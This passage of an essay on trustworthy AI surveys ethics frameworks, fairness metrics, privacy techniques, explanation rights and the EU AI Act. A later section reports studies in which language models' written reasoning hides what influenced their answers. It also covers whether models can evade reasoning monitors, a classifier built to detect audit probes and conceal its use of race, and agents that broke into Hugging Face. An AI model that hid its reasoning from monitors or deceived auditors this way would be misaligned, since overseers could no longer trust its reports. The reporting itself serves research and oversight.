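The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a process for managing risk and lists properties that engineers can look for in a trustworthy system. Such a system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair "with harmful bias managed". NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other properties. For example, a tool that ranks applicants at random is useless even if it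 is private and transparent.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* came out in September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it keeps the structure of the 2024 edition, with a finer classification of risks and new rules for grading them. The framework also has a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI.

| | EU experts, 2019 | OECD, revised 2024 | UNESCO, 2021 | NIST, 2023 | China, 2025 |
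|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, transparency, data protection, safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | A footnote | Means to override or retire a harmful system | Humans decide where effects are irreversible | Ability to shut a system down | Comes first among the principles |
| Catastrophic misuse | No requirement | Misuse in general only | No principle | Weapons added in a 2024 supplement | Keep weapons data out of training |

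The European group came close to including loss of control. Its draft had a passage on AI that improves itself without supervision and might stop sharing human values. The drafters thought this very improbable but potentially very harmful. Smuha recalls that members argued about the subject until the last hour of the last meeting, and Klöver and Fanta report that two prominent ethicists threatened to leave if the passage stayed. A footnote survived, which records that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. The debate concerned distant possibilities such as conscious machines and machines with their own morality, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 needed neither consciousness nor their own morality to do so.

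In 2024, the OECD added safeguards for overriding, repairing or decommissioning AI systems. These safeguards work only if someone decides to use them, and OpenAI's on-call staff did not in June 2026.

The Chinese framework is the most direct about both dangers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the framework's principles begin with a system of human control, and that it proposes excluding sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training. The drafters also warn that extremists could acquire such knowledge through retrieval, in which a system looks up documents while it answers. Filtering the training data doesn't prevent this, because the system can find the documents later.

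The earlier lists of principles have gaps because no language model in 2019 could help anyone make a virus. But governments and companies still use these lists, and a company could satisfy all seven European requirements on paper without checking whether its model helps people make weapons.

### Whether the world agrees

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich, is the study most often cited for the claim that the world has converged on principles. The researchers coded the values in 84 documents and found no principle that appeared in all of them. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. Fewer than half mentioned beneficence (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) or solidarity (6).

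Jobin and her colleagues found an emerging convergence around the first five principles, but wide differences in how the documents interpreted them, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. Under "justice", some authors meant avoiding biased data, and others meant sharing the benefits of AI or protecting jobs. An employer and a trade union could therefore both accept the principle and still disagree about whether it was just for the employer to lay off half its recruiters.

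Governments differ in the same way. China, as a UNESCO member, adopted a text that rules out mass surveillance, but it operates one of the largest camera networks in the world. Wang Yingchun, a Shanghai researcher quoted in China Daily (2025), says the Chinese framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. A European regulator would accept humanity's survival as an AI safety goal but might see "social stability" as a reason to censor. In the United States, the meaning of "trustworthy" has become partisan. In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework.

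The choice of documents also affects the counts. About 40% of the 84 came from the United States or Britain, and none came from an African or South American country, except through international bodies. The researchers read English, German, French, Italian and Greek, so they couldn't include untranslated Chinese documents. The documents also borrowed from one another, so the counts partly measure copying, as they do in MIT's database of AI risks. AI4People drew its principles from six earlier documents, the European group drew on AI4People, and later authors have drawn on the European group.

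Agreement on the terms used in ethical principles has some value. If an applicant in Brazil complains that a ranking tool is opaque and unfair, the company can't claim to be unaware of such standards. But the lists of principles don't define how much unfairness is too much.

### What medicine has that AI lacks

The European principles came from medical ethics, so critics have asked whether they can work outside medicine. Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that the principles depend on four conditions that AI development lacked.

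Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a legal duty to put it first. AI developers work for companies, whose aims may differ from those of the people their systems affect. Medicine also has a long professional history, with codes and traditions that set standards for good doctors, and tested ways of turning principles into practice, such as consent procedures and ethics committees. A doctor who behaves badly can lose their licence or face a lawsuit, but no comparable licensing body can strike off a software engineer. Mittelstadt concluded that agreement on principles might hide deep disagreements about what they require.

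Accountability has changed most since 2019. The EU AI Act has turned several of the European requirements into legal duties backed by fines, and a tribunal has held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot. Methods have improved in part. Developers now run many more evaluations, but RAi UK found in 2025 that engineers still could not connect their metrics to legal compliance. Professional norms have hardly changed, and participants at Dagstuhl in 2024 were still hoping for medicine-style licensing within twenty years. Developers' aims are no closer to those of the people their systems affect than they were in 2019.

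Medicine's history suggests that accountability matters more than the other conditions. American doctors had a shared aim, a code and a long tradition in 1932, when officials began the Tuskegee study, which left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for 40 years. After the press exposed it, Congress passed a law in 1974 that required review boards for research on people. Beauchamp and Childress published their principles in 1979. If medicine is the model, principles work best when law already backs them, so it is important to know whether writing principles delays the law.

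### Ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger thinks people often organise and cultivate ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He calls this ethics washing, and he accused his own group of taking part in it.

According to his account, which Klöver and Fanta report, the group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens by the state, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" everywhere. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave a similar account and singled out the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. The final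 version uses "critical concerns" instead.

In article extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger calls the guidelines a compromise of which he is "not proud" but also the best text on the subject in the world. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019), who worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out, shares his disappointment.

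Metzinger's account is strong evidence that industry weakened the document, since two members gave it independently of the companies and the change is visible in the text. It is weaker evidence of ethics washing, which he defines as requiring an intention to delay legislation. Industry was not responsible for every deletion. The passage on long-term risks was removed after ethicists objected to it, and Smuha writes that members' opinions on the most disputed points often did not split between industry and everyone else.

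Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. In June 2019 it published a second set of recommendations, which asked the Commission to explore binding rules and to consider compulsory audits and advance checks for systems that can greatly affect people's lives. According to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019), the group also called for a ban on citizen scoring, although one member, Fanny Hidvegi, still found the text vague.

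Smuha argues in defence that the Commission had asked the group for voluntary guidelines, that expert groups have no power to make law, and that ethics and law need each other. The AI Act largely supports this, and its preamble refers to the seven requirements. The Act addresses three of the four red lines: it bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by police, and requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines. It leaves out the fourth, autonomous weapons, because it doesn't cover military uses.

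It is hard to say how much credit the guidelines deserve, but they probably affected the wording of the law more than its existence. Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation before she became Commission president in late 2019, so a law was probably coming anyway. When the Commission published its first plan for the law in February 2020, two ethicists from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that it had failed to listen to its own experts.

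Metzinger's charge applies better to companies' own principles. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the promise in February 2025, and nobody could make the company keep it.

### Testing for bias against privacy

The requirements can conflict, even for sincere developers. In the hiring example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority and that the tool shortlists five of them, along with 95 of the other 900. Minority applicants are then shortlisted at a rate of 5%, less than half the 10.6% rate for everyone else. To meet the fairness requirement, somebody has to notice this disparity, but the applications don't state ethnicity, and the privacy requirement is a reason not to collect it.

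The employer could ask for it on a voluntary form. If only half the minority applicants answer, the employer would expect to find two or three of those 50 on the shortlist, compared with five under equal treatment. Chance alone would produce a result that low between 11% and 25% of the time, so the employer couldn't tell whether applicants were being treated unequally. People who have suffered discrimination may also be the least willing to answer.

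The employer could instead use software that guesses ethnicity from names. Suppose the software recognises 80% of the minority applicants and wrongly labels 10% of the others as minority applicants, so that it mislabels 110 people in total. The apparent rates would be 7.9% and 10.4%, and a gap of more than half would shrink to about a quarter. This method is less accurate and may also be more intrusive, because the employer would hold a guess about every applicant's ethnicity that nobody agreed to.

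A technique from 1965 called randomised response protects people better. Each applicant tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Only about a quarter of the people who say yes would then belong to the minority, so an answer reveals little about any one of them. If a share y of a group says yes, the estimated true share is

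2y − 0.5

On the shortlist, about 27.5% would say yes, which gives the correct estimate of 5%. But the coins add so much noise that the estimate would typically be off by about nine people when the true number is five. Over 100 such vacancies, the expected estimate would be 500, give or take 87. Equal treatment would give 1,000, so the gap would be obvious. A large recruitment platform can therefore test for bias while protecting privacy quite well, but a small employer has too little data to do so.

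The European group added a section on trade-offs after commenters asked for help with such conflicts. Developers should identify the conflict, weigh the options and document their choice. If no option is ethically acceptable, the system "should not proceed in that form". Some rights, such as human dignity, must not be traded off. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data to detect bias.

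None of this determines how much of applicants' privacy an employer should give up to be more certain about bias. The group's list doesn't settle the question either, because the group considered all seven requirements equally important. The employer is also a poor judge, because choosing privacy lets it avoid collecting evidence that it discriminates. A regulator or an independent auditor could hold the ethnic data instead and report only the gap between ethnic groups, although applicants would then have to trust the auditor or regulator.

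## Fairness, privacy and explanation in ethics, law and computer science

An auditor who reports the gap between two ethnic groups must choose which gap to measure, and an ethicist, a lawyer and a computer scientist might each choose a different one. Privacy and explanation raise the same problem. Fairness, privacy and explanation are all among or behind the seven European requirements, and researchers have written more about them than about the other requirements. They account for 119 of the 183 publications that Kowald and colleagues reviewed.

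### Equal error rates and equal precision

Most ethical accounts of fairness hold that people shouldn't fare worse because of the group they belong to. Computer scientists have turned this into several measures, but a system usually can't satisfy two of the most popular ones at once.

Suppose a benefits office uses a tool to flag claims that may contain an overpayment, and freezes payments on each flagged claim for ten weeks while staff check it. The office handles 1,000 claims from each of two groups. People in the first group often have irregular earnings, so half of their claims contain an overpayment, compared with a fifth in the second group. In both groups the tool flags 80% of the claims that contain an overpayment and 20% of the correct claims.

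| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an overpayment | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Correct claims | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 100 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are right | 400 of 500, or 80% | 160 of 320, or 50% |

The tool has equal error rates, so a person with a correct claim runs the same 20% risk of a frozen payment in either group. But a flag is right 80% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second, which means the tool's precision differs between them. Staff who noticed this would have a reason to take flags on the second group less seriously.

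Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why the office can't simply fix the precision. If p is the share of claims with an overpayment, PPV the precision, FNR the share of overpayments that the tool misses and FPR the share of correct claims that it wrongly flags, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

To reach 80% precision in the second group while still finding 80% of the overpayments, the office would need a wrongful flag rate of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. A person with a correct claim in the first group would then be four times as likely to have their payments frozen as one in the second. The average delay for people with correct claims would be two weeks in the first group and half a week in the second.

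In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool used in the United States to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct, because the groups reoffended at different rates. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so high-risk ratings that were equally accurate for both groups made unequal error rates unavoidable.

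Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version for tools that give each person a probability. They set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people who score 30% do reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who don't. Call these averages x and y. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals p, the share of its members who reoffend, so

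p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, and therefore p(1 − x) = (1 − p)·y

If x is below 1, then p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x), which is the same number for both groups, so both must reoffend at the same rate. If x is 1, y must be 0, and the tool predicts perfectly. These are the only two ways to meet all three conditions. If a tool nearly meets them, it must predict almost perfectly or the groups must reoffend at nearly the same rate. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to human judges too.

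The theorem does not settle which condition to give up, and the choice depends on what a flag does to people. If a flag freezes a payment, wrongful flags hurt people whose claims are correct, which is a reason to equalise them. If a flag led only to a phone call offering help with the form, unequal wrongful flags would matter much less. Both measures also depend on records of who was a true case. Researchers usually measure reoffending by new arrests, so if police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will seem to reoffend more, and neither measure will correct for this.

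### Why European judges have no formula

EU law prohibits discrimination on certain grounds, a narrower category than unfairness. Most cases about AI will probably concern indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is still lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) explains that a court may therefore rule against a tool that passes a fairness metric, or accept one that fails.

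*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) examines how the EU Court of Justice and national courts decide discrimination cases. Judges settle case by case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage has to be, which evidence counts and whether the defendant's reasons are good enough. They rarely use statistics and have no fixed threshold for an unlawful gap between groups. Wachter and colleagues call this "contextual equality" and consider it deliberate, since a gap can matter more when the harm is grave or the group has suffered long-standing injustice. They also think that judges and regulators, unlike software developers, have the democratic legitimacy to make such choices.

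When judges do use numbers, they have sometimes asked whether the protected group makes up most of the people who lose out. This worked in early cases about women, who are half the population, but it doesn't work for minorities. If a company with 100 white and 10 black employees dismissed all 10 black employees and 10 of the white ones, black employees would be only half of those dismissed, so the dismissals would pass the test. Similarly, a ban on beards excludes Sikh men who keep them for religious reasons, but Sikhs are only about 2% of the bearded men in Britain.

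Wachter and colleagues propose "conditional demographic disparity" instead. For applicants who share some relevant attribute R, such as the job they applied for, let A be the protected group's share of those who succeed and D its share of those who are rejected. There is a disparity if

D > A for applicants with attribute R

The employer's ranking tool shortlisted 75 of 600 men and 25 of 400 women, so women were 25% of those it shortlisted and about 42% of those it rejected. Now suppose that the company was hiring engineers and office staff:

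| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's share of shortlisted | Women's share of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 68 of 425 | 12 of 75 | 15% | 15% |
| Office staff | 7 of 175 | 13 of 325 | 65% | 65% |

The disparity disappears within each job. Women did worse overall because most of them applied for the office jobs, where the tool shortlisted 4% of applicants, compared with 16% elsewhere. Similarly, in the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants to graduate study and 35% of female ones, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Within departments there was a small bias in women's favour.

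The choice of the condition R can make a disparity disappear. If the company's advertisements had steered women towards office work, for example, comparing only applicants for the same job would hide the discrimination. Wachter and colleagues therefore offer the measure as evidence and leave the verdict to a judge, who can ask whether the condition is fair. Amazon added the measure to its bias-testing software in 2020.

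The measure can also reveal discrimination that a rejected applicant would never notice, though usually only the company has the data to compute it. Neither the AI Act nor its 2026 amendment specifies how to measure bias, according to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), so a provider can still pick whichever metric makes its product look fairest.

Even a metric used honestly may be less informative than it seems. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fairness tests of hiring tools and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of how much they might vary. Under an American rule of thumb, it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. If an employer shortlists three of 20 men and two of 20 women, the women's rate is only 67% of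 the men's, but shortlisting one more woman would make the rates equal.

The law also protects fewer people than the ethical idea of fairness does. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the law's list of protected grounds is closed, and the Court of Justice has not explicitly recognised discrimination based on a combination of grounds, such as discrimination against older migrant women. A tool that marks down everyone who applies after midnight may be unfair even if it doesn't disadvantage any group on the list.

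### Hiding in a group, or hiding in noise

Privacy rests on the ethical idea that people should have some say over what others learn about them. European law protects it mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers data about an identified or identifiable person. Anonymous data falls outside the regulation, so companies have a strong incentive to call their data anonymous. The regulation's preamble mentions "singling out" as one way of identifying a person but doesn't define the term.

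Computer scientists offer two main protections for released data. Under k-anonymity, the publisher makes details less precise until every record matches at least k − 1 others on the attributes that could identify a person. For k = 10, a hospital might replace birth dates with five-year bands and addresses with regions until each patient matches at least nine others.

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces the release. The procedure adds random noise so that the result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. For any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

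P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S]

where M is the procedure and ε (epsilon) sets the strength. The coin-tossing technique for asking applicants about their ethnicity has a close relative of this property. A minority applicant answers yes with a probability of 3/4 and anyone else with a probability of 1/4, so no answer is more than three times as likely from one person as from another, and ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

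The noise matters because people can combine exact figures to work out private information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives the example of a company that reports paying its six engineers €550,000 in total. An internal report gives the cost of a team of five of them as €480,000. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

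### What singling out means in mathematics

Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, asked whether either technique meets the legal standard. On their reading, an attacker tries to use the released data to write a description that matches exactly one person in the original data. A ban on every success would be impossible to meet, because an attacker can get lucky without seeing the release. In a dataset of 365 random Americans, the description "born on 15 March" matches exactly one person with a probability of

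365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364 ≈ 37%

Cohen and Nissim therefore compare the attacker's success rate with chance. A description that fits one person in a million would match exactly one of the 365 only about 0.04% of the time. If an attacker's descriptions, each equally rare, do so 10% of the time, the release must have helped. On this definition, a technique is secure if it doesn't noticeably improve attackers' chances.

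Differential privacy provably protects against someone finding a very specific description that fits the dataset but hardly anyone in the wider population. Finding such a description is a form of overfitting, which means mistaking quirks of a sample for general facts, and results that barely depend on any one person give little basis for it.

They also proved that k-anonymity can fail. To keep the data useful, the hospital removes as little detail as possible, so each group of ten comes with a detailed description that few people outside the dataset would fit. An attacker can copy that description and add a condition that one person in ten meets, such as "and whose phone number ends in 7". The new description has about a 39% chance (10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹) of matching exactly one of the ten. A description that specific would almost never match anyone by chance.

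This attacker doesn't learn who the patient is, or even whether the guess worked, so sceptics can fairly question how much harm this one attack does. Cohen later demonstrated a more concrete danger in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022). He used LinkedIn profiles to identify three students in a k-anonymised dataset from the online course provider edX, and showed that thousands more might be vulnerable.

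Cohen and Nissim claim less for differential privacy than its advocates sometimes do. Their proof covers only singling out, not other ways of identifying people, and it assumes that people's records are drawn independently from a population, which isn't true of relatives' records, for example. Releases that each pass their test for singling out can also be unsafe together. In their example, one release contains an encryption key and the other contains a person's record encrypted with that key, so anyone with both can read the record.

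The strength of differential privacy also depends on ε, which is chosen by the people applying it. The US Census Bureau set a total ε of 19.61 for the 2020 census figures that states use to draw voting districts, after users complained that earlier versions were too inaccurate. At that value, the inequality allows a result to be over 300 million times as likely with a person's data as without it. Real attackers would probably learn far less than this worst case, but the formula alone guarantees little at such a high ε.

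### What the regulators advised

The EU's advisory body on data protection, the Article 29 Working Party, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2014. It advised that people in a k-anonymous group should no longer be at risk of singling out, but warned that others could still infer things about them. For example, if everyone born in 1964 in a hospital's table had a heart attack, a neighbour who knows a patient was born that year learns the diagnosis. The Working Party was more guarded about differential privacy, holding that even the noisy results remain personal data while the organisation keeps the original data. Cohen and Nissim reply that the Working Party did not support its assessments with mathematical analysis.

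Its successor, the EDPB, issued a draft replacement for consultation in July 2026, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which sets three tests. The first, "No Record Isolation", requires that no combination of values in the released data be unique to one person, and assessors can generally check it from that data alone. A table in which every record is identical to nine others would pass, so this test alone misses the attack that Cohen and Nissim describe. The second concerns links to other data. The third, "No Inference", is much closer to the mathematicians' approach. Where nobody can trace how an inference works, the assessor can produce the release twice, with and without one person's records. If the inference works only when those records are included, it relies on that person's data.

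Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that differential privacy limits this comparison in advance. It also separates a privacy violation from ordinary knowledge. Somebody who learns that "green is a popular colour" may guess that Connor likes green, but the guess would be just as good if Connor had never taken part in the survey.

In its draft guidance, the EDPB has dropped the rule that keeping the original data makes everything derived from it personal data. Following a 2025 ruling of the Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*, it now treats anonymity as depending on who holds the data. A hospital's statistics may be anonymous for an outside researcher even though the hospital can still trace them to patients. According to *Anonymisation After SRB*, a legal commentary, the draft doesn't advise on when to use k-anonymity or differential privacy,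 and it gives no acceptable value for ε, which sets the strength of differential privacy.

It also does not explain how good a test has to be. If developers train an AI model on 1,000 people's records and a test wrongly reports one record in a thousand as recoverable, chance alone would produce about one report, and a leak affecting two or three people would not stand out. Yet the EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. Brännvall and colleagues want testers to try their methods first on cases with a known answer, as makers of medical tests do, and to state the smallest leak they could have detected.

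The EU's Digital Markets Act obliges Google to share search data with rivals, and the European Commission has specified how to anonymise it. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) reports that about 44% of the search records are unique. Under the EDPB's draft, a unique record is personal data only if someone can also tell whose it is. But the researchers also linked dozens of records into detailed profiles of users and their movements.

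### A right to meaningful information

People who are refused a loan or a job need reasons to decide whether to contest the decision or what to change. The GDPR gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed over whether this includes an explanation of the individual decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that it does not.

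The Court of Justice has since strengthened the right. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the employer's ranking tool probably makes the decision about the applicant ranked 101st, whose application nobody reads.

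In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula isn't enough, because she couldn't use it. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

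Under the Court's standard, an explanation must be intelligible and must describe what really happened. Software for explaining AI decisions is better at meeting the first requirement. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, explain decisions after the fact when a model is too complicated to read. LIME makes many small changes to a person's data, records how the output changes and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP takes the difference between a person's score and the average score and divides it among the facts about that person.

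Suppose that the average credit score is 50. The model would give an applicant 60 based on income alone, 40 based on address alone, and 70 based on both. SHAP averages the effect of each fact over the two orders in which they can be added. Income adds 10 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so it gets 20. The address subtracts 10 if it comes first and adds 10 if it comes second, so it gets zero. These values correctly add up to the 20 points between the average and the applicant's score, but an applicant who reads that the address made no difference would be misled, since without it the score would have been 60.

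Blair Bilodeau and colleagues showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that this problem is general. For many kinds of model, SHAP and similar methods can be no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would change if an input changed. Explanations can also hide misconduct. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that used race to make decisions about real people. Both methods probe a model with artificial data, so the classifier was designed to detect that data and stop using race, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. The explanations then pointed to harmless features.

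Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed another kind of explanation in 2017, the counterfactual, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been €3,000 higher". Anybody with access to the model can check it by changing the income and running the model again. The Court came close to adopting the idea in 2025, when it suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. But many counterfactuals can be true at once, so a bank could mention the €3,000 and leave out that a different postcode would also have been enough.

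### Asking a language model for its reasons

The employer's tool runs on a language model, so a user can ask it why it rejected someone. It will produce clear and polite reasons, and many "reasoning" models also write out their steps before answering. These reasons and steps may not describe what produced the decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, and looked at the cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In another 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and explained that it had carried the one. Its internal activity showed that it had instead estimated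 the sum and worked out the last digit along separate paths.

In the study closest to the employer's case, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) gave language models realistic recruiting tasks in which the applications differed only in signs of race and sex. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of black and female candidates, but the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. A rejected man who asked for the reasons would have received a sincere-sounding list that didn't mention his sex.

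Monitoring a model's written reasoning works better on hard tasks. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor when a task is too difficult to do without writing out the steps. In 2026, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues asked models to reason under restrictions, for example about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers. This helps to explain why the agents' recorded reasoning was so useful to investigators of the July 2026 break-in. This advantage for monitors may be shrinking, since Anthropic's Kaplan reported in December that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its reasoning better than earlier models.

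Ranking one application is an easy task, so the reasons a model gives for its ranking deserve little weight. The employer can learn more by changing the names on 1,000 applications from men's to women's, running the tool again and counting how many decisions change. If 60 change, sex affected those 60 decisions, whatever reasons the model gave.

### Why some translations worked

That test is a counterfactual, and the more successful translations all depend on a similar comparison. Conditional demographic disparity compares people who applied for the same job. Differential privacy compares a release with the one that would exist without a given person's data. Lawyers already used such comparisons, since a discrimination claim needs a comparator and data is personal only if it relates to somebody. The mathematics made these existing legal questions exact enough to test. LIME and SHAP started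 instead from a question that engineers found convenient, how to divide a model's score among its inputs, which nobody had asked in court.

Making modest claims also helped. Cohen and Nissim defined a necessary condition for data to be anonymous but did not claim that it was sufficient. This let them show that k-anonymity falls short without settling everything that the GDPR means by identification. Wachter and colleagues left the verdict to the judge. People who say that a tool is fair because its error rates are equal claim far more, and as the benefits office example shows, somebody using another measure can easily contradict them.

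Mathematical definitions of fairness, privacy and explanation do not determine what is acceptable. A judge can decide how large a disparity is acceptable in one case after hearing both sides. But choosing ε or a set of counterfactuals affects millions of people at once, and currently the organisation that holds the data usually makes that choice.

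## Trustworthy AI as a legal duty

Most governments have responded to AI with ethics guidelines and recommendations. The EU chose binding rules instead, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, and its AI Act turns most of the requirements in the 2019 guidelines into duties that regulators can enforce with fines. The Act doesn't specify how fair or accurate a system has to be, so companies, standards committees and regulators will have to decide.

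### Four tiers

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers, mostly by their purpose, and an employer's software could fall into any of them. The Act bans software that judges applicants' emotions from their faces during a video interview. Software that ranks applications is allowed but high-risk, so its provider (the company that develops and sells it) has to meet a long list of duties. A chatbot that answers applicants' questions only has to make clear that it is a machine. The Act adds no duties for the company's spam filter.

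The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and building face databases from images scraped from the internet. The ninth ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Breaking a ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

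The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classes an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system keeps a product safe, or is itself the product, and that product already needs an outside safety check, as lifts and medical devices do. The second is when the system's purpose appears on a list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for both.

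| Article | Requirement | What it could mean for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life, including foreseeable misuse | The provider considers recruiters who never look below the top ten |
| 10 | Use suitable data and examine it for bias | The provider checks whose past hiring decisions the tool learned from |
| 11 | Write technical documentation | A regulator can see how the provider built and tested the tool |
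| 12 | Log events automatically | Investigators can reconstruct how the tool handled an application |
| 13 | Give users clear instructions | The employer learns which groups the tool ranks less accurately |
| 14 | Design for human oversight | A recruiter can understand and overrule a ranking |
| 15 | Be accurate, robust and secure | Hidden text in a CV can't push it to the top |

Societal and environmental well-being, the remaining item on the ethicists' list, has no counterpart here. The Act leaves it to voluntary codes of conduct.

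Article 9 also requires that the risk left over after all these measures be "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify who decides. Since the provider runs the risk management, it makes that judgement, against thresholds it must set before testing. One vendor might accept a tool that misses 15 of every 100 strong applicants, another might accept only five, and both could be complying with the Act. A regulator can still intervene, even against a system that meets every requirement, if it finds that the system puts people's health, safety or rights at risk.

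### A hiring tool on its way to market

The tool that ranked the employer's 1,000 applicants is used for recruitment, which is on the list of high-risk uses. But Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its own system is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm and fits one of four descriptions. The system may do a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to one format. It may improve work that a person has already finished, or detect where decisions depart from an earlier pattern. Or it may only prepare for an assessment, for example by translating applications.

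The ranking tool doesn't qualify for this exemption, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, and scoring applicants on their likely performance is profiling. In draft guidelines from May 2026, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission says that human involvement doesn't affect classification, so the tool is high-risk even though a recruiter makes the final decision. The Commission also says that regulators should assess linked systems as a whole, so the vendor can't avoid this classification by splitting the scoring between two products.

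A harder case would be a tool that gives no scores and only shortens each application to five lines. The vendor could call this preparation. But a recruiter who reads 1,000 summaries decides without seeing what they leave out, and if the summaries mention career gaps more often for women, the harm is much the same. The vendor decides whether the tool counts as preparation, writes down its reasons and enters the system in an EU database. The entry would have included a short summary of those reasons, but the European Union deleted that requirement this July to cut costs. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment. Journalists and rejected applicants can't, and will see only which of the four descriptions the vendor relied on.

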